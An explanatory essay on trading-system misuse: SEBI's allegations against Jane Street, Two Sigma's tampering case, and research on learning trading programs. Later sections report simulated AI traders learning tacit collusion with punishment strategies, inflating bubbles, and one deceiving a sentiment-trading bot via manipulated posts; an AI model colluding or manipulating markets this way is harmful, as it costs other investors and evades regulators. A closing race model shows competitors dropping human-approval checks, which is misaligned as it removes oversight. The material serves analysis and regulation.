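The trades that ruined Knight Capital were accidental, but in two later cases the authorities accuse people of deliberately abusing trading systems they had permission to run. India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accuses the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating a share index. American prosecutors accuse Jian Wu, a researcher at the investment manager Two Sigma, of secretly altering the firm's models to raise his own pay.

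### Bank Nifty and its options

In April 2024 the press covered a lawsuit in New York in which Jane Street accused others of using its secret trading strategies without permission. The reports mentioned Indian options, which led SEBI to investigate. On 3 July 2025 SEBI issued an interim order without a hearing, and the full text is attached to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). An interim order states the regulator's provisional findings, so its conclusions are still allegations.

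Most of the order concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares, and options on it. A call option pays out if the index ends above a fixed level, called the strike, and a put option pays out if it ends below. Trading is heaviest on the day the options expire. On 17 January 2024, one such day, turnover in Bank Nifty options was 353 times the turnover in the shares themselves. SEBI counts each option as the value of shares that would gain or lose the same amount in a small price move. About 1.6 million traders traded the options, but only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the index's top banks. Anyone with enough money to move the share prices could therefore affect prices in the much larger options market.

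Between January 2023 and March 2025, Jane Street made 365 billion rupees in India. (A billion rupees was worth a little over $10 million in October 2026.) It earned 433 billion on index options and lost 77 billion on shares and futures. SEBI ranked the days by the firm's profit on Bank Nifty options, picked out the expiry days among the top 30 and ended up studying 18 days closely. It alleges one pattern of manipulation on 15 of them and another on the other three. Because SEBI started from the most profitable days, these numbers don't show how often the firm traded this way or whether the same trading sometimes lost money.

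### 17 January 2024

SEBI examined the most profitable of those days in detail. Bank shares opened sharply lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. From 9:15 to 11:47 a.m., Jane Street bought a net 43.7 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and futures. It made about 235,000 purchases in the shares alone, roughly 30 a second, and in most of the stocks it accounted for 15 to 25 per cent of all trading. Meanwhile it bought puts and sold calls, which added a bearish position equivalent to 321 billion rupees of shares, 7.3 times its net purchases of shares and futures. From 11:49 until the close, it sold the shares and futures.

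Two options show how the bearish side made money. At 9:22 a.m. a put with a strike of 47,200 cost about 200 rupees, and a call with the same strike cost 186. By 3:29 p.m. the put was worth 1,135 rupees and the call almost nothing. Someone who had bought the put and sold the call would have made about 1,120 rupees. The index had fallen 1,105 points, so the two trades together worked much like a direct bet on a fall.

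Jane Street lost money on the shares because it sold them for less than it had paid. For example, it bought 4.46 million ICICI Bank shares at an average of about 997 rupees and sold them at about 983, losing some 62 million rupees. The same calculation for every stock and future in SEBI's tables gives a loss of about 0.6 billion rupees for the day. SEBI put the profit on Bank Nifty options at 7.35 billion, about 12 times as much, mostly because the options position was much larger. A 1 per cent fall costs 0.44 billion on shares worth 43.7 billion, but earns about 3.2 billion on a bearish position of 321 billion.

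SEBI alleges that Jane Street's buying in the morning held the index up artificially, so that the firm could sell calls for more and buy puts for less. Its selling in the afternoon then allegedly pushed the index down, which made its options position more valuable. On this theory, the losses on shares were the cost of the scheme. They came to about 2 billion rupees over the 15 days, according to later parts of the order extracted by TaxTMI (2025).

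### The arbitrage defence

Jane Street told its staff the trading was "basic index arbitrage trading", as ThePrint's *US trading firm Jane Street to contest India ban* reported. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or a close equivalent, where it is expensive. The firm also said SEBI misunderstood standard hedging and had "consistently rebuffed" its attempts to talk since February, according to Tiwari and Modak.

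There really was a gap to exploit that morning. The prices of a call and a put with the same strike imply a level for the index:

implied level = strike + price of call − price of put

At the end of the first minute of trading, the 47,200 call cost 303.65 rupees and the put 171.35, so the options implied an index of about 47,332. The index based on actual share prices was 518 points lower, at 46,814. *More than arb*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, also reports an opening gap of more than 500 points, or 110 basis points. An arbitrageur should buy the shares and sell the index through options until the gap closes. Jane Street did both, and by 9:22 the gap was down to about 9 points.

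These prices also complicate SEBI's theory. If the firm's buying was pushing up call prices, the 47,200 call should have risen, but it fell from 304 to 186 rupees in those seven minutes while the index climbed. SEBI could answer that without the buying, the call would have fallen further to match the cheap shares.

The sizes of the trades are much harder to reconcile with arbitrage. The two sides of an arbitrage should roughly match, so that the trader profits from the price gap between them whichever way the index moves. In the first eight minutes, Jane Street bought 5.7 billion rupees of the six biggest bank stocks and their futures, and took on a bearish options position of 87.5 billion rupees, 15 times as large. Even by late morning, the shares and futures it had bought could offset only about a seventh of the options position it had added, and the rest was a bet that bank shares would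 fall.

Betting on a fall is legal by itself, and it was reasonable after HDFC Bank's results. A source told Risk.net that the firm was running parallel strategies, and that the mix may have led to the accusation. One program could have been closing the price gap while another bet on a fall. But SEBI argues that Jane Street knew it would sell the shares by the evening, and so knew that its buying was supporting prices only temporarily. If the people running the bearish bet counted on that support, the arbitrage explanation fails. The firm's internal messages and instructions would be better evidence of this than its trades, but even they might not settle the question if a program learned its own strategy, as with programs that collude without being told to.

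Some of SEBI's other evidence is weaker than it looks. SEBI calculates that Jane Street's share trades pushed Bank Nifty up by 49,048 points that morning and everyone else's pushed it down by 49,194, when the whole index stood at about 47,000. The method adds up the differences between each trade's price and the price of the trade before it. An impatient buyer who keeps paying the asking price adds to the total each time, even if the price drops straight back. The total is good evidence that Jane Street was buying aggressively, but arbitrageurs also buy aggressively, because rivals are trying to close the same gap. SEBI also argues that the share trades made no economic sense by themselves, but the same is true of one half of almost any hedge.

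The timing is better evidence, because Jane Street kept buying for more than two hours after the gap had nearly closed. New gaps may have opened later in the morning, and the tribunal hearing the firm's appeal could check this using minute-by-minute prices.

### The last hour of trading

SEBI calls the second alleged pattern "extended marking the close". The value of Bank Nifty options at expiry depends on the volume-weighted average price of the bank shares over the last half hour of trading. On 10 July 2024 Jane Street traded little until 2:30 p.m. and then sold about 28 billion rupees of bank shares and futures before the close. It made nearly 40 per cent of all sales in futures on several of the banks, while holding expiring options equivalent to a bearish position of 442 billion rupees. If its selling lowered the final average by 0.1 per cent, the options would have gained roughly 0.44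 billion rupees.

The arbitrage defence fits this day badly. An arbitrageur who has sold the index through options holds shares to offset that position, but Jane Street was selling shares and futures while its options also stood to gain from a fall. The selling could have been innocent, because a trader who wants to keep betting on a fall after the options expire can replace them by selling futures near the close. However, the trader would have to explain why it needed to sell so aggressively in the period that set the value of the options.

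In February 2025 the exchange, on SEBI's instructions, warned Jane Street about very large positions and about trading that seemed intended "to artificially influence the price of the index". The firm replied twice and, according to SEBI, made commitments. SEBI alleges that it used the closing pattern again on three days that May, in options on the broader Nifty index. On 15 May the firm reversed the direction, buying 25 billion rupees of index futures, a quarter of the trading in them during that period, while holding options that would gain from a rise. After the warning, Jane Street could no longer claim ignorance of how the authorities saw such trades, though it could still believe they were wrong.

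If SEBI is right, Jane Street harmed people who bought calls or sold puts at distorted prices, many of them small investors. SEBI adds that 93 per cent of more than 10 million individual traders in futures and options lost money over three years. Jane Street's profits may explain part of this, as SEBI suggests, but small traders often lose money on short-dated options without any market manipulation, and the figure covers far more trading than took place on the days cited in the order.

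### An appeal about documents

SEBI ordered Jane Street to hand over 48.4 billion rupees, about $503 million, as alleged unlawful gains. It did not deduct the firm's losses on shares, citing an earlier ruling that a wrongdoer may not set losses against illegal profits. It also barred the firm from Indian markets until it paid. Patel and Aggarwal (2025) write in *Proof of Market Manipulation* that Jane Street put the money into an escrow account on 14 July 2025 and resumed trading. But according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026), the firm had still not resumed trading in India by October 2026.

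Jane Street complained to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2025 that SEBI was withholding documents the firm needed for its defence. A year later, its lawyers told the tribunal that surveillance reports by the exchange and SEBI had found no evidence of manipulation, according to Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*. Those findings would help the firm considerably if the reports covered the days and trades in dispute, but the exchange also sent the warning of February 2025.

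In October one of Jane Street's lawyers, Darius Khambata, argued that the bank shares rose or fell regardless of what the firm did, and had even risen while it was selling. That would not rule out manipulation, because the shares might have risen further if the firm had not been selling. Jane Street also wanted the names of the other traders, which SEBI had blacked out in its trade logs. SEBI replied that Jane Street was asking for an "absurd" amount of data to delay the investigation, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026).

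On 9 December 2026 the tribunal granted Jane Street partial relief and told SEBI to share additional documents with the firm, according to Business Today's *Jane Street gets partial relief as SAT directs SEBI to share additional* (2026). Moneycontrol Hindi's *SAT से Jane Street को मिली आंशिक राहत* (2026) reported that the detailed order was still to come. The tribunal did not rule on whether Jane Street had manipulated the market.

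*Traders hedge on Jane Street manipulation claims* reports that most traders who spoke to Risk.net about the case were waiting for more facts, but market makers tended to side with SEBI while bankers accepted the arbitrage explanation. Market makers understand this kind of trading well, but some of them compete with Jane Street.

On the published figures, arbitrage can explain why Jane Street bought shares in the first minutes of 17 January, but not why its options position was so much larger. The trading on 10 July looks worse for the firm. Manipulation is still hard to prove, because Jane Street carried out the trades it ordered, whereas Navinder Sarao's spoofing left a record of cancelled orders.

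### Two Sigma's open database

The alleged wrongdoer at Two Sigma worked for the firm, and the firm was at fault for leaving its models open to tampering by staff. Two Sigma manages more than $60 billion and trades on the forecasts of many computer models. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that the firm kept the models' code in a secure file called the Jar, which only its engineers could update. But it kept some live models' parameters, the numbers that control how a model behaves, in a database that other staff could edit without approval. Changing a parameter can alter a model's trades as much as changing its code, so restricting access to the code gave little protection.

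Two Sigma employees knew about the weakness by March 2019. They warned senior managers, but Two Sigma put off effective safeguards until the problem had damaged investment results, according to the law firm Carlton Fields's account of the American regulator's order. The order says one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes between 2021 and 2023, affecting 14 live models that he or people reporting to him had built. Some clients lost about $165 million, and others gained more than $400 million that the firm's intended strategies would not have earned them.

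The SEC (2025) announced a settlement with two of Two Sigma's companies on 16 January 2025. It charged them with breaching their duty to clients by failing to address known vulnerabilities, with supervisory failures, and separately with violating a whistleblower protection rule. Each company paid a $45 million penalty, and Two Sigma had already repaid the $165 million during the investigation. The companies neither admitted nor denied the charges, so the SEC's findings have not been through a trial. Two Sigma told InvestmentNews that it had reported the problem itself in 2023 and promptly repaid the clients who lost money. Both steps are to its credit, but they came at least four years after employees first knew of the weakness.

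If the SEC's account is right, Two Sigma's conduct was closer to recklessness than Knight's, because Two Sigma's staff had told managers that people could change live models unsupervised.

### How copying a model could raise someone's pay

In September 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Jian Wu with securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he secretly changed models after their release so that they mimicked other successful models at Two Sigma, according to Investment Executive. The SEC also sued him, alleging that he told the firm his models produced unique forecasts when they were in effect repeating forecasts it already had, and that he received millions of dollars in incentive pay as a result.

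A copied forecast can look excellent on its own, because the original was good, but it adds nothing. Suppose a firm averages two forecasts of a share's return, and the errors in each have variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter). If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors, the variance of the average's error is

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

The second model halves the variance if its errors are independent (ρ = 0) but doesn't reduce it if the model is an exact copy (ρ = 1). A firm that mistakes a copy for an independent model will pay the second researcher for an improvement it never received and give the original forecast twice the weight it intended. Two Sigma's real system is surely more complicated, but the SEC describes a similar result, in which the firm traded in amounts and concentrations that differed from its intended strategies.

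Putting too much weight on one forecast makes money when the forecast is right and loses money when it is wrong. Because different funds hold different investments, this probably helps to explain why some gained while others lost. Overall, clients came out about $235 million ahead. Anyone who checked only the firm's total profit would have seen nothing wrong, and might have concluded that the researcher deserved his bonus. But one fund's gains did not offset the losses of investors in another, and none of the investors had agreed to the extra risk.

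In a filing quoted by ThinkAdvisor (2025), Wu blamed the firm, attributing the "inadequacy of Two Sigma's controls" to dysfunction caused by a dispute between its founders, Overdeck and Siegel. Poor controls help explain how someone could change the models for two years, but they do not excuse Wu if he knew the changes were unauthorised and lied about what the models did.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described Wu as a fugitive when it announced the indictment in September 2025 (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*). American criminal trials generally cannot begin without the defendant, so the allegations may not be tested in court for a long time.

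### Software, money and access

In its order, SEBI referred to Jane Street's "immense trading, financial and technological prowess", quoted in Global Trading's *SEBI draws the line between trading prowess and market manipulation*. No human team could have priced dozens of options, spotted the gap in the first minute and made 30 share purchases a second across 11 stocks. SEBI impounded only about a ninth of what Jane Street earned on index options between January 2023 and March 2025, and better software probably also explains much of the firm's other profit in India.

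The alleged manipulation depended more on money. To hold up the prices of a group of bank shares, a trader has to buy much of what others are selling. On the morning of 17 January, Jane Street's net purchases of bank stock futures were about 16 times those of the next largest buyer. In early 2025 its foreign companies held an average of 153 billion rupees in Indian government bonds as security for their trading. Jane Street's legal structure also helped. India does not let foreign portfolio investors buy and sell the same shares within a day, so an Indian company owned by the group made those trades while the foreign companies held large positions in futures and options. SEBI accepts that this arrangement did not specifically break the rule.

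The simple method alleged in a later case also suggests that manipulation doesn't require exceptional software. In September 2026 SEBI accused two related Indian entities of using alternating futures trades to distort prices and profit from options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). They allegedly chose smaller, less actively traded stocks, whose prices take less money to move.

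The alleged fraud at Two Sigma required permission to write to a database and managers who did not compare the live parameters with the approved ones. The firm's models were good enough to be worth copying, but the fraud did not require a better algorithm than the firm already had. Someone with similar access to a military targeting system could change a cut-off score like Lavender's, and the officers reading its list might notice only that it was longer.

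Two Sigma could have closed the gap in its controls by requiring a second person to approve each change and keeping a log that researchers could not edit. Such internal checks would help much less in a case like the one SEBI alleges against Jane Street, where the firm itself stood to profit. Outsiders have to catch that kind of misuse, and they were slow to investigate Jane Street. The exchange had a record of every trade from 17 January 2024, but SEBI began investigating only after the press reported on the lawsuit, and it issued its order almost 18 months after the trades.

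## Trading programs that learn to collude

SEBI's case against Jane Street depends partly on what people at the firm knew and intended. A regulator would find intent even harder to prove if a trading program had learned a harmful strategy by itself. In simulations, programs that cannot communicate learn to compete less with each other, as members of a cartel do, and share the extra profit. Nobody has yet documented this between firms in a live financial market.

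### Two traders who know the answer

The main experiments are in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). In the simulated market, each asset expires at the end of the period. A few speculators, usually two, know exactly what it will pay. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A third group, here called steady investors, ignores news about the asset and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent them, and sets a price that limits both its pricing errors and the amount of the asset it has to hold.

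A speculator who knows that the asset is cheap wants to buy it, but buying raises the price. Suppose the asset is worth 12 more than its usual price and each unit bought raises the price by 1. If both speculators buy 4 units, the price rises by 8 and each speculator makes 4 per unit, or 16. Neither can do better by changing only its own order, so this is the competitive outcome (a Nash equilibrium). If they buy only 3 each, the price rises by 6 and each makes 18, the most they could earn by splitting a cartel's profit equally. But a speculator who cheats by buying 4.5 makes 20.25 and leaves its partner with 13.5.

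The researchers score the programs' profits on a scale from competition to cartel:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the example, a profit of 17 each would score 0.5.

### How the programs learn

Dou and his co-authors replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates, called Q, of how much profit each possible order will bring in the long run in each situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 15 order sizes and 3,100 situations, the table has 46,500 entries. After every trade the program updates one of them:

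new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

The number α, usually 0.01, sets how much weight the latest result gets relative to everything learned before. The number ρ, usually 0.95, sets how much later profits matter. The rule has no term for a rival. The program mostly tries orders at random at first, then increasingly picks the order with the highest Q.

The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, each time until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. With little noise and many steady investors, the programs scored about 0.75. A perfect cartel of two in this market earns only an eighth more than competitors do (18 against 16 in the example), so this score meant profits about 10 per cent above the competitive level. Each program made about 54 per period, and the steady investors lost about 108. Under competition those investors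 would still have lost about 98, because they were trading against traders who knew the asset's value. Prices also revealed less about that value than they would have under competition.

### Punishment through prices

Neither program can see the other's orders, but in a quiet market, a price move too large for the asset's value to explain is a sign that someone traded aggressively. The programs learned to respond to such moves by trading aggressively too, which cost both of them money.

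Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order to push the price. A push equal to 0.25 per cent of a program's usual order brought no response on average. Pushes of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all set off the same burst of aggressive trading in the next period, as if the programs were applying a threshold. When the researchers forced one program to trade too much for a single period, it gained at first, and then both programs traded aggressively and lost. In the most convincing test, they removed the last price from the programs' memory. The extra profit disappeared, which shows that the programs needed the price to sustain their restraint.

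According to the researchers, large orders look best early on, when the rival is trading at random, so both programs adopt them. Prices then move a long way and profits settle at the low competitive level. Sometimes the price happens to be moderate. A large order then moves it far again and brings back the low profits, so the Q of a large order after a moderate price gradually falls. The Q of a small order hardly changes, because the programs rarely try one. Eventually the small order has the higher Q and both programs switch to it. They now earn more, which raises its Q further and reinforces the habit. After a big price move they still place large orders, as they learned to at the start, and this works as a punishment.

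This kind of collusion only works if prices are informative, which requires little noise and many steady investors. Without those investors, the market maker concentrates on working out what the speculators know, so the speculators have to hide their orders among the random ones. They then can't see each other's orders either.

### Restraint through bad luck

In a noisy market the programs also made about 54 each, but when the researchers forced one to cheat, the other did not react. Here the programs' restraint came from a flaw in how they learned.

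Suppose a program places a large buy order just as the noise traders happen to buy heavily. The price jumps and the program loses a lot. It lowers Q, its estimate of that order's value, and stops placing the order, so no later results correct the estimate. After good luck, Q is too high, but the program keeps placing the order and later results correct it. Only the underestimates last, and they affect large orders most because a random price move costs more on a bigger order. Every program therefore drifts towards small orders, as a cartel would choose. The researchers call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity", and they call collusion through threats "artificial intelligence".

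The score is high when noise is very low or very high, and lower in between. Where steady investors are scarce, over-pruning is the only mechanism at any level of noise. Over-pruning mostly goes away if α is small enough, because the program then gives less weight to any single unlucky trade.

Over-pruning may not be collusion. Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that a cartel exists only if its members punish those who cheat. They copied a running market, forced one program in the copy to cheat for a period, and compared its rival's behaviour with that in the original. In trading, Q-learning programs showed restraint 86 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, yet the rival never responded to cheating, and cheating was profitable. A program that considered only the current period, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, held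 back even more. When noise was low, rivals did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable.

The low-noise result seems to contradict the earlier experiments, but Tran and Yu's market has no group like the steady investors, and the theory of Dou and his co-authors predicts that threats will fail without one. The rest of the disagreement is mainly about the word "collusion". An investor who gets a worse price loses the same amount whether threats or over-pruning caused it, but a regulator needs to know which mechanism is at work, because better learning cures over-pruning and could make threats work more smoothly.

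### Programs that plan ahead

Basic Q-learning programs like these only react to what has happened. The same team has also studied programs that plan by predicting how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. Dou presented this work in March in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), and the University of Pennsylvania's business school publicised it in October in a Knowledge at Wharton article, *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

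This market includes trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. When an asset becomes more valuable, the planning programs buy more of it than the news justifies. The trend-followers then buy too, pushing the price higher, and the programs sell to them before the price falls back to the asset's true value. The programs can also do the reverse, exaggerating a fall.

Cooperation is harder here than in the simpler market. Once a bubble is large, every speculator has a reason to sell before the others, and if no bubble forms, it is hard to punish whoever failed to buy. The programs overcame both problems with a chain of price triggers, again without communicating. They settled on this strategy when there was a lot of trend-following. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank, suggests that regulators may worry about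 this strategy more than about the earlier result, because it makes prices unstable. The strategy closely resembles promoters talking up a share and then selling it, except that the programs spread no rumours.

A program can also learn to manipulate prices without a partner. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) suggests that a learning program can find round trips, in which it buys and then sells, or the reverse, and profits from the price moves its own orders cause. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a learning trader that controlled a language model's posts on a simulated social network. The trader learned to mislead another program that traded on sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50 per cent. Both programs had been instructed to pursue profit, and the instruction did not distinguish honest profit from dishonest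 profit.

### Herds of similar programs

Programs can also harm a market by all doing the same thing at once. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of trading program on about two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. An arbitrageur was rewarded for profit and penalized for risk and for trading too much. A "manipulator" got a bonus for trading often, and a herd-follower got one for buying what had recently risen. The herd-follower had the most frequent but shortest spells of heavy loss, while the manipulator had the fewest but longest.

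These results are weak evidence about markets. The programs were trained separately, so they never interacted, and their trades did not move prices, so none of them was actually manipulating a market. The findings also rest on one training run per set-up and on inspecting graphs by eye. In two cases, the arbitrageur learned not to trade.

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, supplies a theory in which trades do move prices. In its simplest form,

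price change = β × (direction of the last change) + news

where the direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. A positive β means that herd-followers dominate, and a negative β means that traders who bet against the last move do. Both markets are equally volatile, but if β is as large as a typical piece of news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the herding market and only 1.2 in the other. Limits on volatility or trading volume therefore can't tell a dangerous market from a stable one. Traders who want a profit make things worse in this model, because they earn more by joining the herd than by opposing it.

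A regulator can detect herding by counting how often the price keeps moving in the same direction. Even if β is only a tenth the size of a typical piece of news, about 2,700 observations are enough to detect herding with 95 per cent confidence. A similar check of the cryptocurrency data found no statistically significant tendency for hourly price changes to continue over the whole two years. Herding may still have occurred in short bursts that would not show up in an average.

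The survey reports mixed results for trading programs built on large language models. In one simulated market, similar prompts produced similar trades, which could make the market less stable. But in Federal Reserve experiments, such programs herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information.

### From the laboratory to the exchange

The biggest obstacle to the kind of collusion Dou and his co-authors found is the time it takes to learn. Their programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on stable strategies. If each period were a day on which an option expired, 20 million of them would take nearly 80,000 years. A firm would therefore have to train its program in a simulator and decide which rivals to include.

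The rival a program trains against has a large effect on what it learns. In a separate price-setting game, Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a rival that copied its last price. The model learned to keep prices high but never to punish a rival. When trained against a rival that often undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts. Pairs of copies from either kind of training could earn equal, cartel-like profits. Only copies that had learned to match cuts could make cheating unprofitable, and they did so in just four of nine runs. A program trained in one firm's simulator may therefore not cooperate with another firm's program on a real exchange.

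A trading program might well cooperate with a copy of itself. Dou and colleagues point out that trading firms often build on similar underlying models, perhaps from one supplier. Competition lawyers call it "hub and spoke" when a common supplier coordinates its customers. The programs don't have to be identical, since two that learned at different speeds still made high profits in the experiments.

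Real markets also have more than two informed traders. In the quiet simulated market, the score fell once there were four or more, as expected, because each trader gains more from cheating when the cartel is larger. In the noisy market, the researchers report that the score rose as they added traders, up to nine. Their theory predicts a fall there too, so it is unclear how much having more traders protects against over-pruning by itself.

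A better-designed rival is probably a stronger protection. Programs that over-prune miss profits, and in the noisy market a program that learned more carefully had a strong incentive to take them. The researchers reply that firms may prefer crude programs, because an improvement by one would push the others to improve until nobody earned much. When they let programs choose their own learning speed, the programs could settle on a crude one together. But a newcomer loses nothing by cutting its rivals' profits, and trading firms spend heavily to get ahead of each other. Restraint based on over-pruning probably wouldn't last long in a market that new firms can easily enter. Restraint based on threats is more durable because the incumbents would retaliate, although that would cost them money too.

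The Q-learning results do not always carry over to more advanced programs. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) used neural networks in a more realistic market. Its traders behaved much like an ideal investor who knew how the market worked, but their responses were smaller. In Tran and Yu's trading market, language models with no extra training did not punish rivals unless told to, and they earned no more than competitive profits. One small model that learned by trading against copies of itself earned about as much as a cartel would, but it followed a fixed rule regardless of what its rival did. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested on setting prices, matched price cuts but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Newer models may collude more successfully.

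Goldstein argues that the laboratory results are credible because the programs, unlike human volunteers, do not know that they are in a laboratory. This answers a common objection to experiments on people, but not the concern that the simulated market may differ from a real one, for example because real speculators don't know the asset's exact value.

Outsiders also don't know how many firms use learning programs, or for what. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning, but handling an order is a much smaller job than choosing a strategy. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said that machines in high-frequency trading already showed cooperative behaviour without human input. His claim is hard to test with market data because, as Goldstein notes, nobody has data on which traders use which algorithms.

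### Collusion without an agreement

Regulators have traditionally looked for explicit communication, or at least intent, before treating traders as colluding, because they assumed that people could hardly sustain a cartel without talking. This standard gave them something practical to look for, such as a message or a meeting, and protected honest firms that happened to charge similar prices. Navinder Sarao's emails provided evidence of intent in his spoofing case, because they showed why he wanted orders that would disappear.

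Programs that learn restraint by trial and error leave no such evidence. Their makers may have designed them only to make a profit, and the programs have no intentions in the ordinary sense. Goldstein concludes that regulators may need a different approach but does not propose a specific rule.

A rule based on results alone would catch innocent firms, because profits above the competitive level can come from better forecasts. A regulator would also need to know the competitive level, which is easy to calculate in a simulation but very hard in a real market. Tran and Yu found pairs of programs with nearly identical prices and profits, but only one pair could punish cheating.

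A language model's written plans don't reliably show what it will do, either. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and did retaliate, but other models wrote about price wars and never started one. Such a passage in a firm's records would look like evidence of intent to a prosecutor, but it might not predict the program's behaviour at all.

### The firm that leaves the program running

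A firm that trains a program honestly, tests it carefully and has no reason to expect collusion is not misusing it, even if investors get worse prices. That changes once someone at the firm notices that profits are suspiciously steady or that the program trades less than its forecasts justify.

The firm can then find out more fairly easily by feeding its program a series of invented prices and checking whether the program trades at a loss after a rival appears to have traded aggressively. With a Q-learning program, an engineer can read the answer from the table. If the program punishes rivals and the firm keeps running it for the money, the harm to other investors results from the firm's own choice. That is misuse as defined at the start, whether or not any law forbids it. A manager who suspects the problem and decides not to run the test is acting recklessly.

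Over-pruning is harder to judge. Traders have no duty to other investors to place large orders, and caution after losses is normally a virtue. The firm also has a selfish reason to fix the program, because the excess caution loses it profits. But if the firm realises that its rivals' programs trade just as cautiously, and leaves its own unchanged to avoid disrupting theirs, it is knowingly taking part in the restraint. Competition law might still not cover this, because it is aimed at agreements.

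### Testing rivals together

In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading programs based on neural networks might learn to amplify shocks or to collude. He wanted firms to train these programs thoroughly, test them alongside other programs and keep them within tight risk limits. The committee added in April 2025 that a program that profits from market stress might learn to make such stress more likely.

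Risk limits and kill switches suit accidents like Knight Capital's, in which losses mount by the second, but a colluding program makes steady profits and sets off no alarm. Switching off one of two colluding programs may not help either. In the example with two speculators, a cartel buys 6 units in total, and a single speculator would also buy 6. Investors would get the same price as before, and the remaining firm would keep all the profit. To restore competition, somebody would have to retrain the program instead of switching it off, or bring in another trader. Circuit breakers might interrupt a bubble created by planning programs, but they wouldn't stop programs from colluding by holding back their trades.

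*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the annual conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole, proposes separate markets that keep a human fallback. The proposal addresses a broader concern than collusion, which is that AI agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to predict the agents. A separate market would give investors somewhere else to trade if prices in the main market stopped making sense, but it would also split buyers and sellers between two markets, which usually makes trading more expensive in both.

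Hall's idea of testing programs together best fits the evidence on collusion, because each program can look harmless by itself. Tran and Yu's method of forcing one program to cheat could reveal how the others respond. Testing programs together requires a copy of the market that includes rivals' programs, which no firm can get. An exchange or a regulator could get them if firms had to hand over their software for testing. Jane Street's lawsuit over its strategies suggests that firms would resist, since a trading program is worth much less once others have studied it.

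## How competition makes controllers give up checks

Rivalry makes trading firms guard their programs, and it can also weaken the checks that a firm or an army puts on its own machines. If one side makes its program wait for a person's approval and the other doesn't, the careful side may lose. So controllers may remove a check they want to keep, even though they understand the danger.

### A race between two teams

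Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, put this argument into a simple mathematical model. They had in mind teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they say it also fits other races in which finishing first is a large advantage. Each team has a capability c, which the model picks at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

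c − s

wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s, so the losers' precautions make no difference. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. Real teams may be in this position early on, when they know their resources but not how hard the problem is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, so they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5. At that point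 each expects a payoff of 0.25, which is worse than under complete safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Neither team gains by cutting further, since a cut to 0.4 would lower its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24.

With n teams that know nothing about capability, each chooses

s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with five teams it wins only a fifth of the time. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 1, and shows the chance of disaster.

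| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Outcomes are worse in every column when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts its safety heavily, because it has no other way to win. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's lead limits how much safety it can keep. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety of 0.2, because if it chose more, the second team could overtake it by cutting safety.

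The harmful knowledge in the model is about capability, so this does not necessarily count against military rivals being open about safety. A government that discloses which of its weapons need a person's approval mainly tells rivals about its safety, although it may also reveal how fast those weapons can react.

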